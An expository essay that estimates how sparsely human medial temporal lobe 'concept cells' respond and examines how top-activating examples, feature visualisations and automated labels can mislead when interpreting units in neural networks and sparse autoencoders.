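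The researchers recorded 993 units, of which 132 responded to at least one picture. To find units that responded consistently to one person or thing, they measured how well a threshold on a unit's activation could separate pictures of that person or thing from all the others. They called a unit invariant if this separation was better than for any of 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Fifty-one units were invariant, though eight of them responded to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. Eight of the responsive units fired both to a person or thing and to its written name, and to no other name.

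*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) used a similar search to study memory in 17 patients. In the morning, the researchers screened 100 to 150 pictures and chose up to twelve that units responded to. In the evening, they showed these pictures again with their written names, and the patient memorised a story built around them. Of 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one of the chosen pictures. Removing the 25 that responded to more than one left 314 "selective" units. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, and Niediek and colleagues call only these concept cells. In the hippocampus and amygdala, the concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their picture appeared, while the patient was recalling that item, so they can become more active without the picture.

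Here, "selective" means only that a unit responded to exactly one of at most twelve pictures. The researchers excluded units that responded to two. This criterion is easy to meet. A cell that responds to 3 percent of everything a person knows, or 300 things in 10,000, has a 72 percent chance of not responding to any of the other eleven pictures in a random set of twelve. In *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience*, which used only a few images, 45 percent of the neurons in the hippocampus counted as selective, though the study notes that they were selective only relative to those images. Conversely, Niediek and colleagues note that any of their unresponsive units might have been a concept cell for something that nobody showed.

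### What one response in a hundred implies

Let $a$ be a cell's sparsity over everything the patient knows, and let a session present $S$ items. If the items are a random draw and the cell responds to each independently, the number of responses $k$ has a binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{S}{k} a^k (1-a)^{S-k}$$

Here $a^k (1-a)^{S-k}$ is the probability of responding to $k$ particular items and not to the others, and $\binom{S}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose those $k$ items. For a cell that responds to 1 percent of all items, the probability of exactly one response in a session of 100 items is $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{99}$, or 37 percent. The table compares this cell with three others.

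| Sparsity | Things that drive the cell, out of 10,000 | No response in 100 items | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 36.6% | 37.0% | 26.4% |
| 3% | 300 | 4.8% | 14.7% | 80.5% |

If we pick out a cell because it responded to something, finding that it responded to nothing else is very weak evidence that it is a grandmother cell. Among cells that respond at all, 99.5 percent of those in the first row respond exactly once, as do 58 percent of those in the third. A single response therefore favours the hypothesis that the cell responds to one thing over the hypothesis that it responds to a hundred by less than two to one.

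The silent cells are much more informative. If every cell were of the first kind, a session of 100 items would produce a response in one cell out of 100. If every cell were of the third kind, it would produce a response in 63 out of 100. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used a form of this argument in 2005, when they gave three reasons not to claim that single neurons code for single things. Some of their units responded to more than one individual, and they had tested only a tiny part of what a patient might recognise. Finding any effective pictures in such short sessions also suggests that each cell responds to more than one.

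Later recordings support the third reason. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports that 785 of 4,917 units (16 percent) responded to at least one of 100 pictures. That is 16 times as many as we would expect if each cell responded to one thing in 10,000. Researchers prefer pictures of things that the patient knows well, and the brain may devote more cells to those. But this selection would have to raise the number of responsive cells sixteenfold for the first row of the table to be correct.

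### An estimate from all the cells

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. They started by treating every sparsity from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on the responses. For a single cell with one response in 100 items, this gives a probability density proportional to $a(1-a)^{99}$. It peaks at 1 percent, and 95 percent of the probability lies between 0.24 and 5.4 percent. Out of 10,000 familiar things, a cell in that range would respond to between 24 and 540.

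Data from one cell are therefore compatible with a very wide range of estimates. Waydo and colleagues narrowed the range by analysing all the units in each session together, including the unresponsive ones. They had 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. With the threshold of five standard deviations, their mean estimate was that a cell responds to 0.54 percent of objects. They combined this with an estimate that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, which implies that each cell responds to about 50 to 150 of them. An experimenter who found one of these objects would on average have missed more than 98 percent of those that the cell responds to.

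The same figure implies that a typical picture activates some 5 million of the billion or so neurons in the medial temporal lobe. The Aniston unit was probably one of a very large group, and the experimenters happened to have a wire near it.

Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations raises the estimate to 1.2 percent, though some of the extra responses are probably random fluctuations. Some recorded cells may have nothing to do with objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive units raises the estimate from 0.54 to 0.9 percent. Other biases make the estimate too high. Familiar pictures probably evoke more responses than unfamiliar ones would. An electrode of the kind Waydo and colleagues discuss may also have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify only one to five units on it, because most neurons stay silent throughout. For these reasons, they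 regard their result as an upper bound.

They also consider that the cells may signal how recent or familiar a stimulus is, rather than what it is. A cell might then respond to one or a few of the several hundred things the memory system is tracking at the time. The sparsity would still be below 1 percent, but the label "Aniston" would be wrong, and showing more pictures of other actresses might not reveal the error.

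Waydo and colleagues assumed that all cells have the same sparsity, but their own check raises a doubt about this. At a sparsity of 0.54 percent, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures should find about 16 responsive units, which together respond to 17.9 different pictures. The real sessions averaged 8 responsive units, which together responded to 16.4. They considered the overall agreement very good because the model came fairly close on how often two units responded to the same picture. But half the predicted number of units responded to nearly the predicted number of pictures, as we would expect if a few cells responded often and most hardly ever.

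### Two populations of cells

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014), Magyar and Collins tested this possibility on medial temporal lobe (MTL) recordings that Mormann and colleagues had published in 2008. Patients had seen 97 pictures on average, and the published graphs showed how many units responded to none of them, to one, to two, and so on. Magyar and Collins pointed out that these counts are enough to estimate how sparsity varies among cells.

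They first gave every cell the same sparsity. The best fit for the hippocampus was 0.26 percent, and it was very bad. Their measure of misfit should have been around 4 and was about 510. They then let some cells be completely silent, which helped a great deal but still predicted too few cells with exactly one response. Finally they allowed two groups of cells, each with its own sparsity. This fitted the hippocampus well, with about 7 percent of the cells responding to 2.6 percent of the pictures and the other 93 percent responding to about 0.1 percent. (Their detailed results give 6 and 94 percent.)

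The next table compares the counts for the 1,194 hippocampal units with the numbers we get from the two models, using the rounded estimates in the detailed results.

| Pictures that drove the unit | Units observed | One sparsity for all | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | under 1 | 18 |

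A model with a single sparsity cannot produce both the many silent cells and the 15 cells that responded to four or more pictures. The two-population model also fits the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, but it fits the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex badly. Magyar and Collins don't claim that exactly two groups exist. The data can't separate groups with similar sparsities, so the 0.1 percent is an average over cells that may differ a lot.

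Under the model, of the 113 hippocampal units that responded to exactly one thing in a hundred, about 99 would come from the nearly silent majority and 14 from the more active minority. A unit with one response therefore most likely responds to about ten things in 10,000, rather than the hundred that the single response alone would suggest. A unit with two or more responses almost certainly belongs to the active minority and would respond to about 260 in 10,000.

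It also shows how far the published examples are from the typical cell. The active minority makes up 6 percent of the cells but accounts for roughly 60 percent of the responses. Cells that responded at all did so to 1.8 percent of the pictures on average, but the average across all cells, including the unresponsive ones, was 0.26 percent. Papers usually illustrate and describe the responsive cells, so a reader who generalises from them will overestimate how readily cells in this region respond by a factor of about seven.

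The sorting of impulses also matters, because a multi-unit that contains two neurons responds to whatever drives either of them. In the supplement to their 2005 paper, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe a wire that picked up one neuron responding to Aniston and another to the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Poor sorting would have made these look like one unit that responded to both. When Magyar and Collins allowed for this by assuming that two thirds of the units contained two neurons, the sparsity of the nearly silent group fell to 0.06 percent, and its share of the hippocampal cells rose to 96 percent.

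### From sparsity to concepts per cell

Even a very low sparsity may be too high for a local code. Suppose that a person has $T$ concepts in all, that each cell takes part in representing $c$ of them, and that seeing a picture activates $m$ concepts at once. The probability that a given active concept is one of the cell's own is $c/T$, and the picture gives the cell $m$ such chances to respond. As long as both numbers are small compared with $T$, we have

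$$a = \frac{m \times c}{T}$$

For a million concepts and a sparsity of 0.06 percent, $m \times c$ is 600. Each cell therefore helps represent 600 concepts if a picture activates one concept, or 30 if it activates 20. In a local code, each cell represents only one concept ($c = 1$), so a single picture would have to activate 600. Magyar and Collins conclude that the measured sparsity is much too high for a local code.

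This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of a million concepts. Estimates of how many objects people recognise start at around 10,000, which makes $m \times c$ equal to 6. A photograph of Aniston could easily bring six concepts to mind, such as her name, her profession and a programme she appeared in, so a local code would fit. If the electrodes also miss nine in ten neurons because those neurons never fire, the sparsity of the nearly silent group is ten times lower. Magyar and Collins argue for the larger number because they count individual memories as concepts, and people can remember thousands of pictures from a single day. That is reasonable for the hippocampus, which is central to memory for events, but Bowers limits his hypothesis to familiar categories. On that narrower count, the arithmetic still counts against grandmother cells in the active minority, where a cell would respond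 to hundreds of things out of 10,000, but it doesn't rule them out among the nearly silent majority.

A cell can help represent many concepts without standing for a property they share. Magyar and Collins describe a proposal of this kind from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, in which a small set of cells, called a "chunk assembly", represents each concept.

The binomial formula treats the items that drive a cell as scattered at random, but they are often related. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Magyar and Collins suggest that such a cell might represent a memory of the show, or something else that a picture of Aniston calls up. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* gives evidence against a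 simpler explanation, that Kudrow's picture reminds the patient of Aniston. Cells that responded to several associated pictures began responding after 253 milliseconds on average, while cells that fired when a cue made a patient recall a picture began firing after 409.

To find out whether an "Aniston cell" responds to anything else, researchers should therefore start with her co-stars and other things the patient associates with her. People who look like her are also worth including, because some neurons are tuned to facial features. But testing related images isn't enough. The same 2005 supplement describes a cell that responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to pictures of Aniston with Pitt, and no one would have guessed the second response from the first.

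### An index that ignores the strongest response

Some reports of sparseness in the brain give figures around 0.3, hundreds of times the estimates above. Much of the difference can come from the definition. The *Treves-Rolls sparseness*, which Rolls and Tovee introduced for recordings from monkeys, uses firing rates directly and needs no threshold. If $r$ is a cell's mean firing rate for a stimulus, then

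$$a_{TR} = \frac{(\text{mean of } r)^2}{\text{mean of } r^2}$$

where both means are over all the stimuli. For a cell that fires at one fixed rate to 1 percent of stimuli and is silent otherwise, the index is 0.01, the same as the sparsity. Magyar and Collins show that the two can be very different when the cell also responds weakly to other things.

Suppose a cell sees 1,000 pictures. It fires 10 impulses per second to one of them, 1 impulse per second to 350 others, and none to the remaining 649. With a threshold of 5 impulses per second, its sparsity is 0.001. The mean rate is $360/1{,}000 = 0.36$, and the mean squared rate is $(100 + 350)/1{,}000 = 0.45$. The Treves-Rolls index is $0.36^2/0.45$, or 0.29. If the cell's strongest response had been zero, the index would have been 0.35. So the index almost entirely describes the weak responses, and it hardly changes when we remove the response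 the cell would have been named after.

An average over cells can also mislead, because some neurons in this region, probably ones that regulate their neighbours' activity, fire steadily to everything and have an index near 1. Treves and Rolls reported an average of 0.34 for one type of cell in the monkey hippocampus. Waydo and colleagues compare their 0.54 percent with about 33 percent from Rolls and Tovee, and conclude that the human cells are much sparser. They may well be, but comparing a thresholded fraction with this index can't establish it.

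Magyar and Collins prefer the threshold because rare, strong responses are easy for other neurons to read. This makes sense for a cell whose responses are either very strong or close to zero. But their argument assumes, as Bowers does, that the weak responses don't affect later neurons.

### Recordings that found a distributed code

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after studying similar patients. They recorded 432 well-isolated neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala while patients classified objects in a single session, a design meant to be closer to ordinary viewing. On average, a neuron encoded 26 percent of the objects. In the hippocampus, 28 percent of neurons encoded several objects and 18 percent encoded only one; in the amygdala, the figures were 30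 and 19 percent. According to Medical Xpress' *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (2015), only one of 1,532 recorded neurons behaved like the concept cells of earlier studies.

The gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. A cell that responded to 26 percent of everything would respond to about 25 of 97 pictures, but none of the 1,194 hippocampal units in Magyar and Collins's data responded to more than 12.

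Papesh and her colleagues suggest that repetition made the cells in earlier studies selective. Their patients saw each image six times, while some earlier volunteers saw the same image up to 50 times, and memory for a particular image might sharpen a neuron's response to it. Repetition may explain some of the selectivity, but it does not explain the 2005 screening session, in which patients saw each picture only six times and the responsive units still responded to just 3.1 percent of the pictures.

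The definition of a response may matter more. Medical Xpress describes a system in which small responses from thousands of neurons represent an object, and a threshold of five standard deviations discards most small responses. If Valdez and colleagues counted weaker changes in firing, the two groups could be describing the same cells, with rare strong responses on top of many weak ones, as in the example of the 1,000 pictures. A single session also leaves out the search for pictures that drive the available cells, so it should reveal fewer concept cells. The study does make it hard to conclude from a cell's strong response to one person that the cell has no part in representing anyone else.

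### Larger samples are still samples

We can estimate how many items a claim of exclusivity requires. If a cell ignores $S$ randomly chosen items, we can be 95 percent confident that its sparsity $a$ is below about $3/S$, since at that sparsity the probability of no response, $(1-a)^S$, is about 5 percent. A hundred items rule out sparsities above 3 percent. The 500 images in *A human single neuron dataset for object recognition (2025)* would lower the limit to 0.6 percent if they all showed different things, but they come from 50 categories with ten images each. To lower it to one thing in 10,000, we would need 30,000 items. Showing each item six times for one second would take 50 hours without a pause, and the sessions in 2005 lasted about half an hour.

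A researcher can easily test an artificial network on 30,000 inputs, and can run a language model on ten million tokens. The rule still applies, but $S$ is smaller than the number of tokens suggests, because neighbouring tokens are usually about the same thing. In the 2005 test sessions, 89 pictures showed only 14 people or things on average. Similarly, a thousand tokens from one article about owls are closer to one test of an "owl unit" than to a thousand tests.

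Rare inputs can also be missing from a sample altogether. If something occurs on one token in a hundred million, a random sample of ten million tokens has about a 90 percent chance of not containing it. This calculation applies only to the kind of input that was sampled. Magyar and Collins point out that a cell that is nearly silent for famous people might respond often to musical tunes, so its sparsity depends on the class of stimuli as well as the cell. A unit tested only on web pages could likewise behave quite differently on computer code or long private conversations, and testing it on more web pages would not reveal the difference.

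Artificial networks also have silent units, such as the latents of Templeton and colleagues that never activated in ten million tokens. If we treat the tokens as independent, each of these latents probably activates on fewer than three tokens in ten million of similar text. Some may never activate on anything, and others may respond to something the sample didn't include. Neuroscientists have the same uncertainty about silent neurons and usually can't resolve it after the session ends. A researcher with a language model can write or collect texts about whatever the sample is likely to have missed and run the model on them.

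## Collecting the strongest responses, and what selecting them does

Most claims about what a unit represents start from a short list of the inputs that activated it most strongly. Researchers find these inputs in a dataset or construct them, and then a person or a language model reads them and writes a label. The choices made at each step affect the label. Random directions, and even networks that have learned nothing, can produce lists that look meaningful.

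### Ranking a dataset

To collect top examples, a researcher runs the network on a dataset, records how strongly each input activates each unit, and keeps the highest few for every unit. One pass through the data produces the lists for all the units. In a language model every token has its own activation, so each example is a token with some of the text around it. Someone then looks for a property the examples share. An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually use a second language model to write a short label from each latent's examples.

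The choice of dataset limits what the list can contain. If a unit responds to both owls and error messages, its list will contain only owls when the dataset is nature writing and only error messages when it is computer logs. If the dataset mixes the two, whichever subject produces slightly higher activations can fill the whole list.

Lists of top examples are usually short, with ten to twenty passages of text, or 60 images in the work of Zhou and colleagues on object detectors. A short list makes a pattern easy to see, but every example comes from the top of the unit's range. Some recent methods therefore add weaker examples. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model reads up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the latent's nonzero activations. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, without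 treating the top examples differently. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to include weaker examples: labels based on top examples are more concise and specific, but have lower sensitivity.

The length of the passages determines which causes of an activation a reader can see. The examples in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* contain up to 32 tokens before the activating token and none after it. Leaving out the later text loses little in a left-to-right model, because a token's activation can't depend on what follows. But if a latent is active because a character saw an owl 200 tokens earlier, the passage won't include the owl. Short passages therefore favour labels about single words and phrases, while long ones can show a topic or a plot but also contain more coincidences that a reader could mistake for the cause.

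### Constructing an input

A dataset contains only what somebody collected, so researchers also generate inputs designed to activate a unit strongly. For an image network, a program starts from random noise and computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats these steps many times to produce a *feature visualisation*. This process alone tends to produce meaningless patterns, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother and more natural pictures. These constraints make the pictures readable but also influence what they show.

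Optimisation can blend things that a unit responds to separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit whose visualisation was a yellow dog merged with a bathtub, whatever the starting point. The photographs that activated the unit most strongly would probably have shown dogs and bathtubs separately.

Text is harder to optimise, because there is nothing halfway between two words. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) therefore let the input to BERT, a language model from 2018, be any vector, whether or not it matched a word. Across 924 neurons, the optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word in BERT's vocabulary. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words activate a neuron to only about 3 percent of its potential, and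 they doubt that a word can explain a neuron. But the optimised vectors hardly resembled words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, on a scale where "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67. For 99.7 percent of the neurons, the nearest word wasn't the one that activated the neuron most. BERT never receives such vectors in ordinary use, so the other 97 percent of the range may have no bearing on how the neurons respond to text.

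De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, to write the input instead. The copy receives a direction and writes a short text, and its reward depends on how closely the studied model's activations on that text line up with the direction. Anyone can check the result by running the studied model on the text. In a test on SAE latents, a batch of eight texts activated the intended latent 89 percent of the time. For 30 percent of the latents, the texts produced a higher activation than anything in the researchers' corpus, so the top corpus examples of those latents did not reach the highest activation that readable text can produce.

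However, a model that labelled latents from the generated texts described them less well than one that read passages from the corpus, even though the generated texts activated the latents more strongly. This may be partly because the generated texts were less varied.

Corpus search did much worse on directions the researchers had built for 334 known concepts, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. A language model read eight texts for each direction and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 96 percent of the time with generated texts and 61 percent with the best passages from ten million tokens. A corpus is likely to contain good examples of an SAE's latents, because the SAE learns them from ordinary text, but it may not contain good examples of a constructed direction.

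### A perfect list and 9 percent of the variance

Selection can make one influence on a unit look like the only one. Suppose that concept X occurs in one input in a thousand and adds 10 to a unit's activation. Everything else the unit responds to adds up to random noise $n$ with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$a = 10x + n$$

Here $x$ is 1 if X is present and 0 if not. We run a million inputs, of which exactly 1,000 contain X. Noise alone will probably never push the activation above 5. Inputs with X have activations around 10, and probably none falls below 6, so the top 1,000 inputs are the 1,000 that contain X.

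The variance of $10x$ is $10^2 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.1, so X explains this share of the unit's total variance:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 1} \approx 9\%$$

The other 91 percent of the variance comes from influences that don't appear in the list. The unit still detects X almost perfectly, since a threshold of 6 separates the inputs with X from all the others. As with Bowers's grandmother cells, whether the remaining variance matters depends on whether later units apply such a threshold or also use the weaker responses.

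The top of the list stays convincing even when X has a much smaller effect. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller effects and gives the expected number of inputs that contain X.

| X adds | Variance explained by X | X among the top 20 | X among the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 20 | about 900 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 20 | about 405 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 11 | about 130 |

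In the third row, someone who reads the top twenty examples finds X in every one, although X explains less than 1 percent of the variance and most of the top 1,000 inputs don't contain it. Even in the last row, more than half of the top twenty contain X, and most readers would conclude that the unit represents X.

A short list can also make a label too narrow. Suppose again that X adds 10 to the activation, and that part of the noise comes from a second property Y, such as the past tense. Half of all inputs have Y, whether or not they have X, and Y raises the activation by 1. Y explains about 23 percent of the variance, more than twice as much as X. Half of the top 1,000 inputs have Y, as in the whole dataset, so Y does not stand out in the full list. But about 19 of the top 20 have Y, because inputs with both properties have the highest activations. If X is owls, a reader of the short list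 might label the unit "owls in the past tense", though it detects owls in any tense.

Real units show a similar gap between their strongest activations and the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from those that cause the highest.

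### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether top examples reveal anything special about units. They used AlexNet, the photograph classifier, and a network trained on handwritten digits. For several units, they displayed the images that activated each one most, taken from data the network had not trained on. In the digit network, the images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for another shared a diagonal stroke. They then selected images the same way for a random direction in the layer's activation space instead of a unit. These images also seemed to belong together, and they concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

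The experiment relied on judging images by eye, with no reported counts, so it can't show that units and random directions are equally meaningful. It does show that coherent top images are weak evidence that training gave a unit its own concept, because directions drawn at random after training, which training could not have singled out, also had coherent top images.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated AlexNet's activation space at random, which keeps all the information but turns each axis into a mixture of the original units. It then scored how well the part of an image that activates an axis overlaps with the part that contains a given concept. Rotation lowered interpretability significantly, and for most concepts the best single unit scored higher than the best mixture. So units in AlexNet do tend to line up with concepts, and Szegedy and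 colleagues' conclusion was too strong.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind on SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and others with some random parts. For each of 200 latents, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top sequences, and a second copy used the label to predict which of 100 test sequences activated the latent. Half of the test sequences did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and about 0.87 for a version in which every decoder vector had to stay close to a random starting point.

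"Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still lets training determine up to 36 percent of a vector's squared length. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7. This setup is closer to Szegedy and colleagues' random directions, and its low scores suggest that training the encoder does make latents easier to label. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment of SAEs.

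### One BERT neuron, three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and recorded the activations of the 768 neurons in its final layer. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. In the Quora dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these three lists would have suggested a clear label for the neuron.

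To find out how common this was, the researchers picked 25 neurons and 33 directions at random and took the top ten sentences for each from one of the datasets. They mixed these with 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how the sentences had been selected.

| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit |
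|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 6.9 |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 5.1 |

The annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the random sentences, so the patterns they found were mostly real. But patterns were just as common for random directions as for neurons, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes of the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each dataset. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest sentences are often neighbours that share a topic, even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction. In the Quora data, the 1 percent of sentences most distant from the others made up 48 percent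 of the entries in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 of those lists. Such outliers explain only part of the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent. Third, annotators vary in how readily they see patterns, and the one who reported patterns most often did so almost three times as often as the one who reported them least.

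Some neurons also carried a signal that held across datasets. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from one band to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. The researchers note that such signals are hard to spot in top examples, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top ten sentences may share a different one.

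They advise using several datasets, and their results suggest keeping a separate list for each. When they compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two datasets, the ranges did not overlap in 62 percent of cases. In those cases, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one dataset, hiding the conflict between the labels. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead drew pooled top examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text sources. Each set of examples came from at least two sources, which makes a shared pattern more meaningful. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur for a neuron that reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

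Current SAE labels have a related problem, as their scores vary with the text used. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) labelled about 250 latents per experiment in two language models and scored the labels in four ways. They repeated this with the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and program code, then measured the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean that a latent's score is the same on every corpus, and 0 that its score on one corpus would not help predict its score on another. The values ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since a latent for program code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the values were no higher than 0.35 even when the researchers drew new examples from the same corpus, which subject matter can't explain.

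The labels' apparent accuracy changed, but the labels themselves changed little by automatic measures of similarity, so this differs from the BERT illusion. These choices also affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did, so a researcher who keeps only the ten best-scoring latents may get a largely different ten with the next sample.

### Whether the pictures help people predict

If top examples or visualisations show what a unit responds to, people who have studied them should be able to predict its response to a new image. Visualisations ought to have an advantage over photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so the top examples may not show which of the two a unit responds to, while an optimised picture could contain only eyes.

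Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on units of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph that strongly activated it, each partly covered by a square. One square was where it lowered the activation most, and the other was where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The study used 323 crowd workers and more than 12,000 trials.

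With no reference images, participants were right 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They could often assume, for example, that covering the main object would matter more than covering the background. They reached 68 percent with feature visualisations, and 66 or 67 percent with the top photographs or a mixture of the two, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both kinds of image helped a little, and the optimised ones had no clear advantage over photographs, which take almost no effort to find. Even with help, participants were wrong about a third of the time, although the test photographs came from the very top of the unit's range.

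Two years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Participants had the easier task of telling one of a unit's most activating photographs from one of its least activating. They were right about 80 percent of the time with top photographs as references, and did worse with visualisations, just as the labelling model in De Schamphelaere and colleagues' work did worse with generated texts. Units in newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet. When the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the extreme, accuracy fell sharply, and with visualisations it fell almost to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of images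 do, so the references mainly helped people recognise the most extreme cases.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualisation can be made entirely independent of how the unit behaves on ordinary images. They also found that, in most layers of an unmodified GoogLeNet, a visualisation of, say, a crocodile produced activations no more similar to those for crocodile photographs than to those for photographs of other things. Other unmodified networks contained channels that never activated on any training image, yet had visualisations that looked just like the rest. Geirhos and colleagues don't regard visualisation as a dead end, but these results suggest that it often shows how a network processes visualisations rather than ordinary images.

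### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which removed what the network itself had learned. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens in a set of passages had activated the latent.

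In the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model random noise in place of words, with new noise each time a word occurred. The scores then fell nearly to chance, so the method doesn't produce good labels for just anything.

The difference between the two controls suggests an explanation. A network with random weights still responds consistently to the same word. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on "owl", and the label "the word owl" will predict its activity very well. The label is correct, but it describes a regularity of the text that any network would preserve. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's top activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would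 expect if those layers respond to more abstract things. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not increase, a difference that the label scores do not reflect.

The scores of trained and random models differed more when the models were smaller, and *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

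Korznikov and colleagues later added a different reason for caution. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common. Someone who read the top examples of every latent would not have learned that the rare features existed, because those features had no latent.

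### What top examples are good for

The main argument for top examples is that they are cheap to collect. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. A researcher can collect top examples for all the units in a single run and use them to decide which units to test properly. Without these lists, researchers would struggle to know what to test, since few people would guess that a network might have a unit for Monarch butterflies or a latent for DNA sequences.

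The hypotheses also often hold up when tested. In Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, labels based on top sequences predicted new cases with 90 percent accuracy, and the test sequences included weak activations as well as strong ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that in a network trained to recognise scenes, individual units correspond to visual concepts that are important for particular kinds of scene. Templeton and colleagues found that changing some of their latents changed the model's output as the labels suggested. Labels have done worse for single neurons in language models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that for most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about the same causal effect as neurons chosen at random.

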